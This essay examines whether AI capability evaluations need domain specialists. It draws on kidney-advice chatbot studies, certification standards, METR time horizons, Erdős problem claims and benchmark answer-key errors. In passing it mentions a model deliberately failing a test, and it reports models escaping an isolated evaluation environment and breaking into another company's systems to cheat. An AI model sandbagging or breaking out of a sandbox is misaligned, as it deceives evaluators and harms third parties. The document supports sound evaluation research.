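# Do AI capability evaluations need domain specialists to certify performance under real conditions?

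## What it means to certify a specialised capability

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. AI companies, government institutes and university groups run these tests to decide whether to release a model, what safeguards it needs, and whether anyone should rely on it for professional work. As people have begun using models in medicine, law, biology, software and computer security, the tests have expanded to cover those fields. Evaluators now have to mark work that most people, including most skilled AI testers, cannot judge.

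A tester with no medical training asks a chatbot how much fluid a patient with diabetic kidney disease, the slow damage that diabetes does to the kidneys, should drink. The chatbot gives daily limits by stage of disease: 1,200 to 1,500 millilitres, then 800 to 1,000, then as little as 600 to 800. The answer is clearly written, the figures look like they came from a textbook, and the tester has to mark it "pass" or "fail".

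In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 42 questions of the kind patients ask to six public chatbots. Five clinicians with expertise in kidney disease or diabetes then assessed the 252 answers without knowing which chatbot had produced each one. A majority of the five judged 30 answers, about 12%, potentially unsafe. One was a fluid schedule from the chatbot Doubao. It set fixed limits without establishing how much urine the patient passed, or whether the patient had swelling or heart failure or was on dialysis, so a patient who followed it might cut down on fluids unnecessarily.

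Another chatbot, DeepSeek, called an early fall in kidney function after protective drug treatment a "good sign", which could reassure someone whose kidneys were getting worse. A third, Kimi, wrote that confirming a persistent protein leak into the urine takes "greater than 3 out of 3 tests". An attentive layperson could catch that error, but most of the 30 failures were harder to spot because the medical vocabulary was sound and the faults were missing qualifications and unwarranted confidence. The clinicians agreed closely about which answers were unsafe (Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters beyond chance, was 0.854), so the findings did not depend on one doctor's opinion. The clinicians who reviewed the 30 failures rated the risks between low and moderate.

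Yu and colleagues had no lay testers, so we don't know how many of the 30 a non-medical tester would have accepted. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) come closer to answering that question in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, which used an older model. Four physicians sorted the model's answers to 150 medical questions into high and low accuracy, and put 44% in the low group. Members of the public then rated a selection of these answers alongside answers from doctors. They found the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' own, and could tell whether a doctor or a machine had written an answer only about half the time. These people were reading as patients would, and a trained tester with a checklist might well do better, but someone with medical knowledge would have to write the checklist.

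### The people and their instruments

A specialist is a person trained and practising in the field under test. For the fluid question, that means a nephrologist (a kidney doctor), who would not count as a specialist if the task were grading a contract. A generalist is skilled in testing AI systems but has no training in the field. She can keep test questions out of a model's training data, run the same prompt fifty times and put an accurate error bar on the result, but she does not know when 800 millilitres a day is too little. The evaluation panel is everyone who designs the test, judges the outputs and signs the conclusion, so it can include both specialists and generalists.

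Panels often write the standard down beforehand so that they don't have to judge each output afresh. An answer key is the record of correct answers, or of tests, against which a grader marks outputs. In *Performance of Reasoning and Comparator Large Language Models on Nephrology Multiple-choice Questions*, Kitano, Masaki and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 209 self-assessment questions that the Japanese Society of Nephrology publishes for kidney specialists renewing their board certification. Marking questions like these requires no medical knowledge, since a program can compare the model's choice with the answer key. Such a program is an automatic grader, meaning that it marks outputs without exercising judgement. Another example is a set of software tests that runs a model's code and reports any failures.

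Open questions are harder because a good answer can take many forms. A panel can write a rubric for them, which is a list of criteria for marking an output. One line of a rubric for the fluid question might be "asks about urine output, swelling and heart failure before giving a limit". Either a person or an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs, can apply the rubric. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) describes HealthBench, a medical test in which physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation and a model does the scoring.

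Any of these graders can accept an output that fails the real standard (a false pass) or reject one that meets it (a false fail). Doubao's schedule would be a false pass if the tester accepted it. A false fail could happen when a chatbot asks about a patient's heart and urine output before it will name a fluid limit. A lay tester whose answer key gives a number could mistake this for evasion and mark the better answer wrong.

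Whether a false pass or a false fail does more harm depends on what the test is for. If the model is to advise patients, a false pass is worse because patients will get bad advice. A false fail is worse when the panel wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because a dangerous ability goes undetected.

### From a test result to a certificate

Product safety has a settled vocabulary that distinguishes testing a thing from vouching for it. The current version, *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines testing as the "determination of one or more characteristics" of an object according to a procedure. ChatGPT's 39 safe answers out of 42 in the kidney study are a test result in this sense. After testing, someone reviews the evidence, decides whether it demonstrates that the object meets the requirements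 and, if it does, issues a statement saying so, which is called an attestation. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), an introduction from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that uses the previous edition's wording, states that testing "does not include an attestation".

ISO/IEC reserve the word "certification" for attestation by a third party, a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user of the product. A maker who attests to its own product issues a "declaration". Carnahan and Phelps add that declarations generally suit cases where failure would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls are available. A broader sense of "certify" is more useful for the question of specialists. To certify is to state, citing specific evidence, that a system meets a stated level of performance under stated conditions. Somebody must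 be able to know that the statement is true, whether the developer or an outsider signs it.

A certificate in this sense needs a claim, which a score alone does not provide. Nobody can judge whether 39 out of 42 is good until someone has specified how many safe answers are enough, and for which patients. The claim must also cover everything that matters to the person relying on it. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, where a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element is not enough to give confidence in its electrical safety. Noticing the omission takes some knowledge of coffee pots. In the kidney study, the equivalent is knowing that heart failure changes the right answer about fluids.

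The test conditions matter as much, and a certificate based on the work of Yu and colleagues would have to state all of them. Yu and colleagues typed each question once, in English, into a fresh conversation on the chatbot's public website, without asking follow-up questions or switching on web search by hand. They ran the tests from one Chinese city between 24 June and 12 July 2026, and they limit their findings to that period because the companies keep changing the products. ISO/IEC call this boundary the "scope of attestation". They also separate verification, which can confirm a claim about results already obtained, from validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. The 252 answers can verify a claim about how the chatbots performed during the test period, but a clinic that wants to give a chatbot to its patients needs validation. The gap between tests and use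 can be wide. Exam-style accuracy is weak evidence of whether a model reasons well over a patient's record, according to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026).

Certification also involves a signed attestation, which is meant to assure people who did not see the test, although ISO/IEC note that it carries no legal guarantee of its own. The body that issues it can suspend or withdraw it, and can repeat the assessment at intervals to check that it still holds. If a chatbot's maker updates it in August, whoever certified the chatbot in July has to decide whether the certificate still stands, but nobody has to revisit a table of scores from July.

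In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute called the science of AI testing "too nascent" for independent evaluations to work as certification. By certification it meant a confident assurance that a system is safe, which is a much larger claim than that a chatbot answers a defined set of kidney questions to a defined standard. The smaller claim is easier to support, but it still leaves open who is competent to make it.

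### Where specialist knowledge enters

Specialist knowledge can enter an evaluation at five points: stating the claim, building the test, elicitation, grading, and signing the conclusion.

Someone first has to specify what the system should or should not be able to do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an association of leading AI developers, describes companies consulting domain experts about how an attack might unfold and which step would stop most attackers. If the experts believe that novices attempting to make a biological weapon would get stuck on laboratory technique, the evaluation should test whether the model can get them past that step. Without their advice, a generalist could easily test textbook biology instead.

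Building the test means choosing the tasks and recording the right answers. Clinical experts wrote the multiple-choice questions for *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) and checked each answer marked correct against the guideline it came from. In the kidney study, two nephrology experts reviewed the candidate questions for relevance, clarity and coverage before the team chose the final 42.

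Elicitation is the prompting, tools, tuning and computing time that a team uses to get a model's best performance. A specialist may know which document to attach, which follow-up to ask, or that a reply is nearly right and needs another prompt. The AI Security Institute has domain experts spend time with a model for similar reasons, sometimes walking it through the steps of a scenario and sometimes giving it only a goal. Yu and colleagues did no elicitation because they wanted to see what an ordinary user would get.

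People usually think of grading first, and it is where the lay tester in the opening example gets stuck. Signing comes last and requires a separate judgement, because a panel can grade flawlessly and still sign a conclusion that the grades do not support. The signatory has to decide whether the tasks, the elicitation and the grades together support the claim, and whether an odd result is a quirk of the test or a warning.

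A team may need a specialist at one of these points but not at another. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common test of hacking ability, an agent has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Designing a realistic target takes security expertise, but a program can check whether the agent found the flag. In the kidney study, by contrast, typing the questions took no medical skill, but judging the replies took a lot.

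In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) observed three university developers for twelve weeks in the summer of 2025 as they built a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching. The developers drafted grading criteria from online best-practice guides but found the criteria too generic. They then paid teaching consultants and other education experts to revise them in three 90-minute workshops, with two experts at a time. One developer guessed that the experts' help would improve the criteria from six out of ten to nine.

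The team also asked experts to grade the chatbot's conversations, but the work proved too tedious, and the developers took over much of it alongside an LLM judge. This division of labour may be a good one, but the team adopted it because experts were short of time and developers were available, not because it had found that the developers graded as well as the experts.

### Three answers

There are three broad answers to whether an evaluation panel needs specialists. One is that specialists must sit on the panel. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI partly adopts this view by asking evaluation teams for domain knowledge. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) calls the role of experts "critical" for complex tasks in specialised fields. It bases this on an experiment in which experts and language models compared the same pairs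 of outputs. How much they agreed varied with the field and the type of task, so a team could not assume that a model's verdict would match an expert's.

Another answer is that generalists suffice when a machine can check success, or when specialists have written the criteria in advance. The AI Security Institute takes this approach in its quickest round of testing, where LLM judges calibrated against human experts' scores apply rubrics written by domain experts. It uses automated tests because they are cheap enough to cover a large share of the capabilities that concern it, but it warns against basing strong claims on them alone.

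The remaining view is that no expert panel can replace a trial in use, such as the randomised trial with kidney patients in *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs*. The Frontier Model Forum does not go that far, but its reasoning supports this view. If novices attempt a simulated attack with and without a model, the difference in their success measures how much the model helps, without relying on an expert's assumption about which step would have stopped them.

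## Stating the claim: a capability that is present and a performance that can be relied on

"This model can find security flaws" might mean that it found one on the fortieth try with an expert steering it, or that it finds nine in ten of the flaws in the code a company gives it to check. Before designing a test, an evaluation panel has to decide which of these claims it intends to certify, because they need different kinds of evidence and very different amounts of it.

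A presence claim is the claim that a system can do a task at least sometimes, given favourable help. A performance claim is that it does the task at a stated rate under the conditions in which it will be used. People who worry about misuse mostly want to know whether a capability is present, since a model that has designed one working attack can probably design another. A hospital or a law firm needs a performance claim because it bears the consequences of the system's failures as well as its successes.

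### What a success proves and what failures leave open

One genuine success is enough to show that a capability is present. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound, because evaluators then know that the system can do at least that much. Failures do not establish an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether better elicitation would have turned them into successes.

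Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, on a test of buffer overflows (memory errors that an attacker can exploit to take over a program). The model exploited 5% of them in the original test. Another team, Project Naptime, then gave it a better scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its steps. With that scaffold, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. An evaluator who had taken 5% as the model's limit would have underestimated it by a factor of at least fourteen. A model might also fail a test on purpose, which could produce the same low score.

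To argue that a capability is absent, evaluators usually rely on proxy tasks. They pick an easier task that any system capable of the dangerous one should pass, and treat failure on it as evidence that the system can't do the dangerous one. This inference fails if the dangerous result can be reached without doing the proxy task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write in *Declare and Justify* that ruling out such alternatives "will likely require significant domain knowledge". For instance, someone who has worked in a laboratory may know that a novice could buy a material ready-made and skip the tested step. Evaluators may therefore need a specialist to support a claim that a capability is absent, even when a program has recorded every failure correctly.

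For misuse, evaluators only have to find everything an attacker could get the model to do, rather than everything it could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle if the evaluators have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. That advantage disappears if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

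### How many attempts each claim needs

Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent. The chance of n failures in a row is then 0.95ⁿ. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one success needs 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4, or 59 attempts. If she stopped after ten, she would have a 60% chance of seeing no successes.

After 59 straight failures, she can say with 95% confidence that the success rate under her conditions is below 5%, but not that it is zero. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would fail 59 times in a row 94% of the time, but an attacker who made 3,000 attempts with it would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

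The performance claim uses the same algebra with success and failure exchanged. Suppose the panel wants to certify that a system fails less than 1% of the time. If the true failure rate were 1% or more, the chance of n attempts without a failure would be at most 0.99ⁿ. The panel can reject that possibility with 95% confidence once 0.99ⁿ falls to 0.05, which requires n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, or 299 attempts without a failure. If one attempt fails, the panel needs 473 attempts in total, with no other failures, to support the same claim.

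The number of attempts needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate, or about 300 for one failure in a hundred and 3,000 for one in a thousand. Somebody has to judge every attempt. At five minutes an answer, a specialist would need about 25 hours to judge 300 answers and 250 hours to judge 3,000, and these estimates hold only if the grader never misses a failure.

In the kidney study described earlier, each chatbot answered 42 questions. Even if a chatbot had given no unsafe answers, that result would have supported only the claim that fewer than about 7% of its answers are unsafe. Calculating that figure also requires treating the hand-picked questions as a random sample of everything patients ask.

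*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how models learn to reason, formalizes the distinction. It assigns each question a probability that the model will solve it and sets two thresholds. Success is practically impossible below the lower threshold, which is close to zero, and reliable above the upper one, δ. Between them, success is erratic. The upper threshold is meant to separate stable capability from "lucky guesses".

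A panel certifying performance has to specify δ, and the right value depends on the consequences of failure, which people in the field usually know best. If the panel is looking for dangerous capabilities instead, it can't dismiss a model that succeeds only some of the time, because a patient attacker who can recognise a good result can make use of lucky guesses.

### Two horizons for one model

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows how much these claims can differ for a single system. METR, which measures what AI agents can do on their own, has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human expert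 would need. The agent's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those chances of success.

In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. Its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Its 80% horizon was about three hours.

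An evaluator could use the 16-hour figure to certify something close to the presence of a capability. On self-contained software jobs that take an expert two working days, this model succeeds often enough that nobody should assume it will fail. But the figure would be a poor basis for handing over such jobs unsupervised, since about half would come back wrong. The three-hour figure is closer to a performance claim. An evaluator could use it to tell a software company that the model should complete about four in five tasks of that length, provided the tasks resemble METR's. Whether one failure in five is tolerable depends on how easily the company can spot the failures.

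METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 (an OpenAI model with a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes) always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Retrying therefore helps only with the mixed third, whereas if every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time. Because results differ so much between tasks, 299 clean runs of one task certify that task alone, and a panel that wants to certify a type of work needs a sample of different tasks.

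METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. As a rough estimate, a logistic curve (the S-shaped type that METR fits) drawn through the two Mythos figures on a logarithmic time scale reaches 99% at tasks of about four minutes. This extrapolates from two points, one of them a lower bound, so it shouldn't be given much weight. But it suggests that a 16-hour horizon might shrink to a small fraction of its length if we required the 1% failure rate used in the previous calculation.

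METR's main caveat is that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An evaluator can therefore certify "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview but has no good basis for "about 16" or "no more than 55".

### Why the conditions belong in the claim

The proviso that the tasks must resemble METR's matters because, without it, different readers will apply a three-hour horizon to different jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and have success criteria that a program can check. The human experts had little background on each task, much like a new employee, so their times are probably longer than someone familiar with the project would need. METR also reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when their work is scored as a whole instead of by an algorithm.

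In automated driving, a vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions its makers designed it to drive itself in, including the places, roads, weather and traffic. Evidence that a company's cars are safe on the dry streets of one city does not show that they are safe in snow. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that the domain is part of the safety claim itself rather than a qualification to add afterwards.

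Some public American data on self-driving cars is hard to use as a measure of reliability. California collected reports of "disengagements", in which a test car's automated system stopped driving or a person took over. The companies chose their own routes, vehicles and testing strategies, so a low rate might reflect a better system or easier roads. Federal crash reports count crashes without the miles driven, so a company can report more crashes because it has more cars on the road. A study of the robotaxi company Waymo did include mileage, 7.14 million miles with only riders aboard, but its comparison with human drivers still depends on matching the places, roads and operating conditions.

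Severe crashes are also so rare that Lin and colleagues estimate it would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving to demonstrate a difference. The three-over-the-rate approximation gives the same order of magnitude. If human drivers had one fatal crash in every 100 million miles, a car would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it did better.

The equivalent domain for a language model is the set of users, inputs, tools, time limits, opponents and consequences it will meet in deployment. Suppose a panel collects 299 safe answers about fluid intake from a random sample of a clinic's patients and certifies a failure rate below 1%. If one patient in a hundred is on dialysis, the sample includes about three dialysis patients. Three safe answers are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 63% in that group. The certificate is therefore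 correct for the clinic as a whole but provides almost no assurance for dialysis patients, who are most at risk from bad advice about fluids.

A generalist can do the arithmetic for any subgroup once someone has named it. Knowing that dialysis is a subgroup worth naming, and that hair colour isn't, takes some medicine. This is probably the strongest reason for having a specialist at the stage of stating a performance claim, before there are any outputs to grade. (Whether the listed conditions match what happens in practice is a further matter, which trials with real users can test.)

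### Competence, coincidence and the word "can"

It still makes sense to talk about what a model can do, even though its results depend heavily on conditions. In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished between competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of her language, and performance, what she actually says on a given occasion. A tired speaker garbles her sentences but still knows the grammar. Similarly, the same model may fail with one prompt and succeed with another. A presence claim is roughly about competence. A performance claim is narrower than performance in Chomsky's sense, which covers any actual behaviour, because it specifies a rate and a set of conditions.

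This suggests a simple definition: a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under some conditions. Philosophers who have examined this definition object that a model can succeed reliably by coincidence. A chatbot instructed to answer every question with "one litre a day" may give the right fluid limit for a particular dialysis patient, but that is no evidence that it can work out a fluid limit. Memorisation causes the same problem in practice. GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect problems that researchers were using to study causal reasoning, so a high score on it could have come from recall.

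Their alternative adapts an old analysis of human ability, on which a person can do something if she would succeed were she to try. Since it is unclear whether a language model tries to do anything, they replace trying with a condition about what best explains the model's output. A model has a capability if, under some background conditions (a prompt, a set of tools, the software settings), its output reliably succeeds across a range of suitable questions when the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task. Outputs with some other explanation, such as recited answers, are not counted.

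Evaluators can find out which explanation is best by changing the question. If a chatbot is really working out a fluid limit, its answer should change when they add heart failure to the patient's history, but not when they reword "how much can I drink?" as "what is my daily fluid limit?" They can run hundreds of such pairs once a specialist has identified which changes affect the correct answer.

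The method has limits. In translation, for example, almost any change to the input matters, so there is little to hold fixed. Researchers also can't always use behaviour alone to choose between two explanations that predict the same outputs, and may then have to look inside the model.

On this account, a model can have a capability even if its refusals make its performance unreliable. A model that declines half of all medical questions and answers the rest perfectly has the capability, because a refusal is not an attempt at the task. A clinic would still count each refusal as a failure, because the patient gets no answer.

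### Who can tell that a success is genuine and new

Specialists matter for claims about reliable performance because there are hundreds of outputs to judge. A claim that a capability is present needs only one success, and recognizing it doesn't take a specialist if someone could write down in advance what success would look like, as in capture-the-flag exercises. Discoveries can have no such answer key, so a specialist may be needed to judge even one.

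The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind thousands of problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, maintains a website that lists more than a thousand of them as open or solved. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had turned up ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open" and had made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

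Bloom called Weil's post, which is no longer online, "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions. The Decoder explains that "open" on Bloom's website means only that he doesn't know of a solution.

GPT-5 had done something useful by finding those papers, which the keeper of the list had missed. It had succeeded at literature search, not mathematics, and the error was to treat "listed as open" as "previously unsolved". Checking the proofs would not have exposed this error, because the proofs were presumably fine, so catching it took someone who knew what "open" meant on the list.

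The same thing happened again within months. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution to Problem 333 that he and a friend, Liam Price, had obtained from GPT-5.2. He suggested that it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had solved it himself in a 1977 paper. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) also describes a systematic search of 700 problems listed as open, by a team led by Google DeepMind. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so a reader who counted all thirteen as new results would have been wrong about nine.

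The claim that the capability was present failed in October but had good support by January 2026. That month, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro on Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. They used a second AI tool, Aristotle, to confirm that the argument was logically valid. In May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about points in the plane. Nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof's correctness and importance in a companion paper.

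In these cases, "solved an open problem" combines two judgements, that the proof is correct and that the solution is new. Machines can increasingly check that a proof is correct, at least when someone has put it into formal logic. To judge novelty, the solvers relied on people who knew the literature, and even they could say only that they knew of no earlier solution. Price told Quanta Magazine that he lacks the mathematics to verify the models' output, and he depends on Barreto to help him find mathematicians who can. Bloom describes a growing number of 100- to 200-page papers that no human has read, for which an AI wrote the proof, checked it and drafted the text.

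A harder case came from biology in September 2026. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its model had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". (CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.) About 950 Claude agents had searched a DNA database for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed that some viruses that infect bacteria had a string of short DNA repeats beside two genes, one for a known enzyme and the other for an unknown protein.

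Anthropic was fairly careful about what was new, saying that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the wider system, including the repeats and the extra protein. Nobody yet knew what the system does. The results were in a preprint that outside scientists had not reviewed, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. Judging whether the two systems are distinct requires a specialist.

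Four days after the announcement, the New York Times published an objection from Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen. He said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work, according to The Irish Times' reprint of the article, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı* reports that his team had studied the system for four years without publishing and had used Anthropic's models regularly for three. He asked whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or with some guidance from his team's work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that Claude had not been trained on users' inputs, and that its biologists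 had no access to records of those inputs.

Anthropic had biologists on the project, and Sellke is a mathematician, so a lack of specialists doesn't fully explain why these claims went wrong. The people who challenged the claims had much more specific knowledge. Bloom knew what one word meant on one website, and Mestre knew of four years of results that no literature search could have found. A panel can recruit someone like Bloom in advance, but it would have needed luck to recruit Mestre.

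A biologist also can't answer Mestre's question about guidance from the biology alone. It is the memorisation problem again, and settling it would take Anthropic's training data and usage records and someone skilled at searching them. Outsiders have only the company's word. The public evidence supports a smaller claim, that Claude agents with high-level instructions identified a gene arrangement that no published work known to Anthropic had described. The equivalent claim in October 2025 would have been that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that Bloom's website listed as open.

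## Building the test: who sets the tasks, checks the answers and draws out the model's best work

Once an evaluation panel has agreed on its claim, someone has to build a test that could support it. They have to describe the real activity, find the steps at which people fail, write tasks that depend on those steps, record and check the right answers, and decide how much help to give the model. Mistakes at this stage carry through to the results, since even a grader that applies the answer key perfectly will give wrong marks if the key is wrong.

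### Finding the step that matters

People who do a job usually know which parts of it are hard. A generalist testing a chatbot's advice on fluid intake would probably ask for the daily limit at each stage of kidney disease, because textbooks tend to put that kind of information in tables. A nephrologist would be more likely to leave the patient's urine output out of the question and see whether the chatbot asked for it.

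For dangerous capabilities, evaluators start from a threat pathway, the steps by which a particular person or group could cause a particular harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the pathway as a ladder to a gate. The gate is the point where the harm becomes feasible, and the rungs are the expertise, money, materials and access an actor needs to reach it. Every actor starts with some rungs in place, and an AI model may supply others.

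On this account, evaluators have to specify the harm, the actor and what the actor already has before asking which bottleneck the model removes. They should also record how the model changes the speed, scale, reliability or secrecy of an attack, which human and physical obstacles remain, and whether the same capability helps defenders.

Most of this is knowledge of the field rather than of AI. Someone who uses a model to write propaganda still needs an audience that trusts it, and someone who uses a model to learn about uranium enrichment still needs centrifuges. CSIS also describes researchers who used AI to design genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, synthesised nearly 300 of the designs and recovered 16 working viruses. The work took expert researchers, specially tuned models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening, so it is much better evidence of what a well-equipped laboratory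 can do with AI than of what a novice can do.

The choice of which step to test can change the finding. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the group with the model would have.) But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect of AI on whether people completed a multistage procedure at the bench. The studies set different tasks, and someone who has grown viruses knows how much of the work a written protocol leaves out. The results can't be compared directly, but a panel that tested only protocol writing would have reported a large effect, and one that tested only bench work would have detected none.

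Specialists can pick the wrong bottleneck too. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of thinking up new biological threats, which experts agree is a bottleneck. A model that fails at this might still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested. The right bottleneck also depends on the attacker's plan, because building a weapon and stealing one require different skills. A panel can limit the effect of a wrong choice by testing several steps and recording why it chose each one, so that another specialist can object.

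### Writing the tasks and the answers

If someone has to mark a task thousands of times, the answer needs to be easy to mark, which usually means short. The alternative is an open answer with a rubric, which takes a different kind of specialist time. Some fields don't have short answers to their hard questions, and it takes a specialist to know where such answers exist.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 contributors who were mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. Every question must have a single answer that a program or an LLM judge can compare with the key. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that frontier research is hard to fit into this form, and that some contributors used multiple choice to ask for the most plausible option instead of the true one. A reviewer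 who does not know this convention may decide that none of the options is right.

Questions can also depend on something their writers took for granted. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which students collected from free online sources. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) points out that MMLU's law questions assume American law, often without saying so. An English solicitor would notice this at once, but a generalist might not. By contrast, any careful reader would notice the problem with an econometrics question that refers to "equation 16" without printing it.

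Specialists also make mistakes in their own questions. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a mathematics test whose contributors had to write out a full solution to each question they submitted. The organisers wanted them to think through their own derivations and never used the solutions for marking. In several cases, a contributor found a mistake while writing and changed the answer. Contributors could then read each other's questions, and their discussions exposed more errors, some of them major. A language model later reviewed every submission.

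Finally, the original authors rechecked every question that no model had solved. This was sensible because every model fails both very hard questions and questions with a wrong answer key, so the scores alone can't distinguish them.

Generalists help build a test by keeping the answers away from the model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a software-repair test in which the research group cuts off network access and deletes the later history of each project so that the model cannot look up how people fixed the problem. Such precautions matter more as models improve. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in a computer-security evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat.

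### Wrong keys in virology and at the research frontier

Gema and colleagues drew 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and had 14 people they describe as experts check all 5,700. The checkers asked whether the question and options were clear, whether there was exactly one right answer, and whether that answer matched the key. They also found the source the students had taken the question from, where they could.

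Gema and colleagues found errors in 57 of 100 virology questions from MMLU. The answer key was wrong for about a third of the 100 (the paper gives both 30% and 33%), and roughly another 15 questions were unclear. One answer in the key recommended sending the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors.

The virology errors are weak evidence that virologists are needed to check answers. Many of the wrong answer keys were for fairly simple questions, such as one asking for the description of a pandemic, and Gema and colleagues suspect that something went wrong when the students copied questions from a textbook. A generalist with the textbook could have caught those errors. But the checkers agreed less about virology than about formal logic. Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two graders agree beyond chance, was 0.67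 for whether a virology question had an error and 1.0 for logic.

Errors on this scale can reorder a ranking. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th in virology when all the questions counted, but joint first when Gema and colleagues counted only the sound ones. The errors also make it impossible to certify high reliability. As calculated earlier, a panel needs 299 straight successes to show a failure rate below 1%, but 299 random MMLU questions would contain about 19 flawed ones, and a flawless model would lose marks on many of them.

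HLE's answers were harder to check because they could not be looked up in a textbook. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, checked the biology and chemistry questions against published research. About 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that the audit covered 321 questions without images and used both independent specialists and an AI agent that searches the literature. In his rounded figures, peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, and the remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

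People with graduate degrees in the relevant fields had reviewed these questions, but Phan and colleagues did not expect them to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. The reviewers were qualified to find wrong answers, but their job was mainly to check whether questions followed the guidelines.

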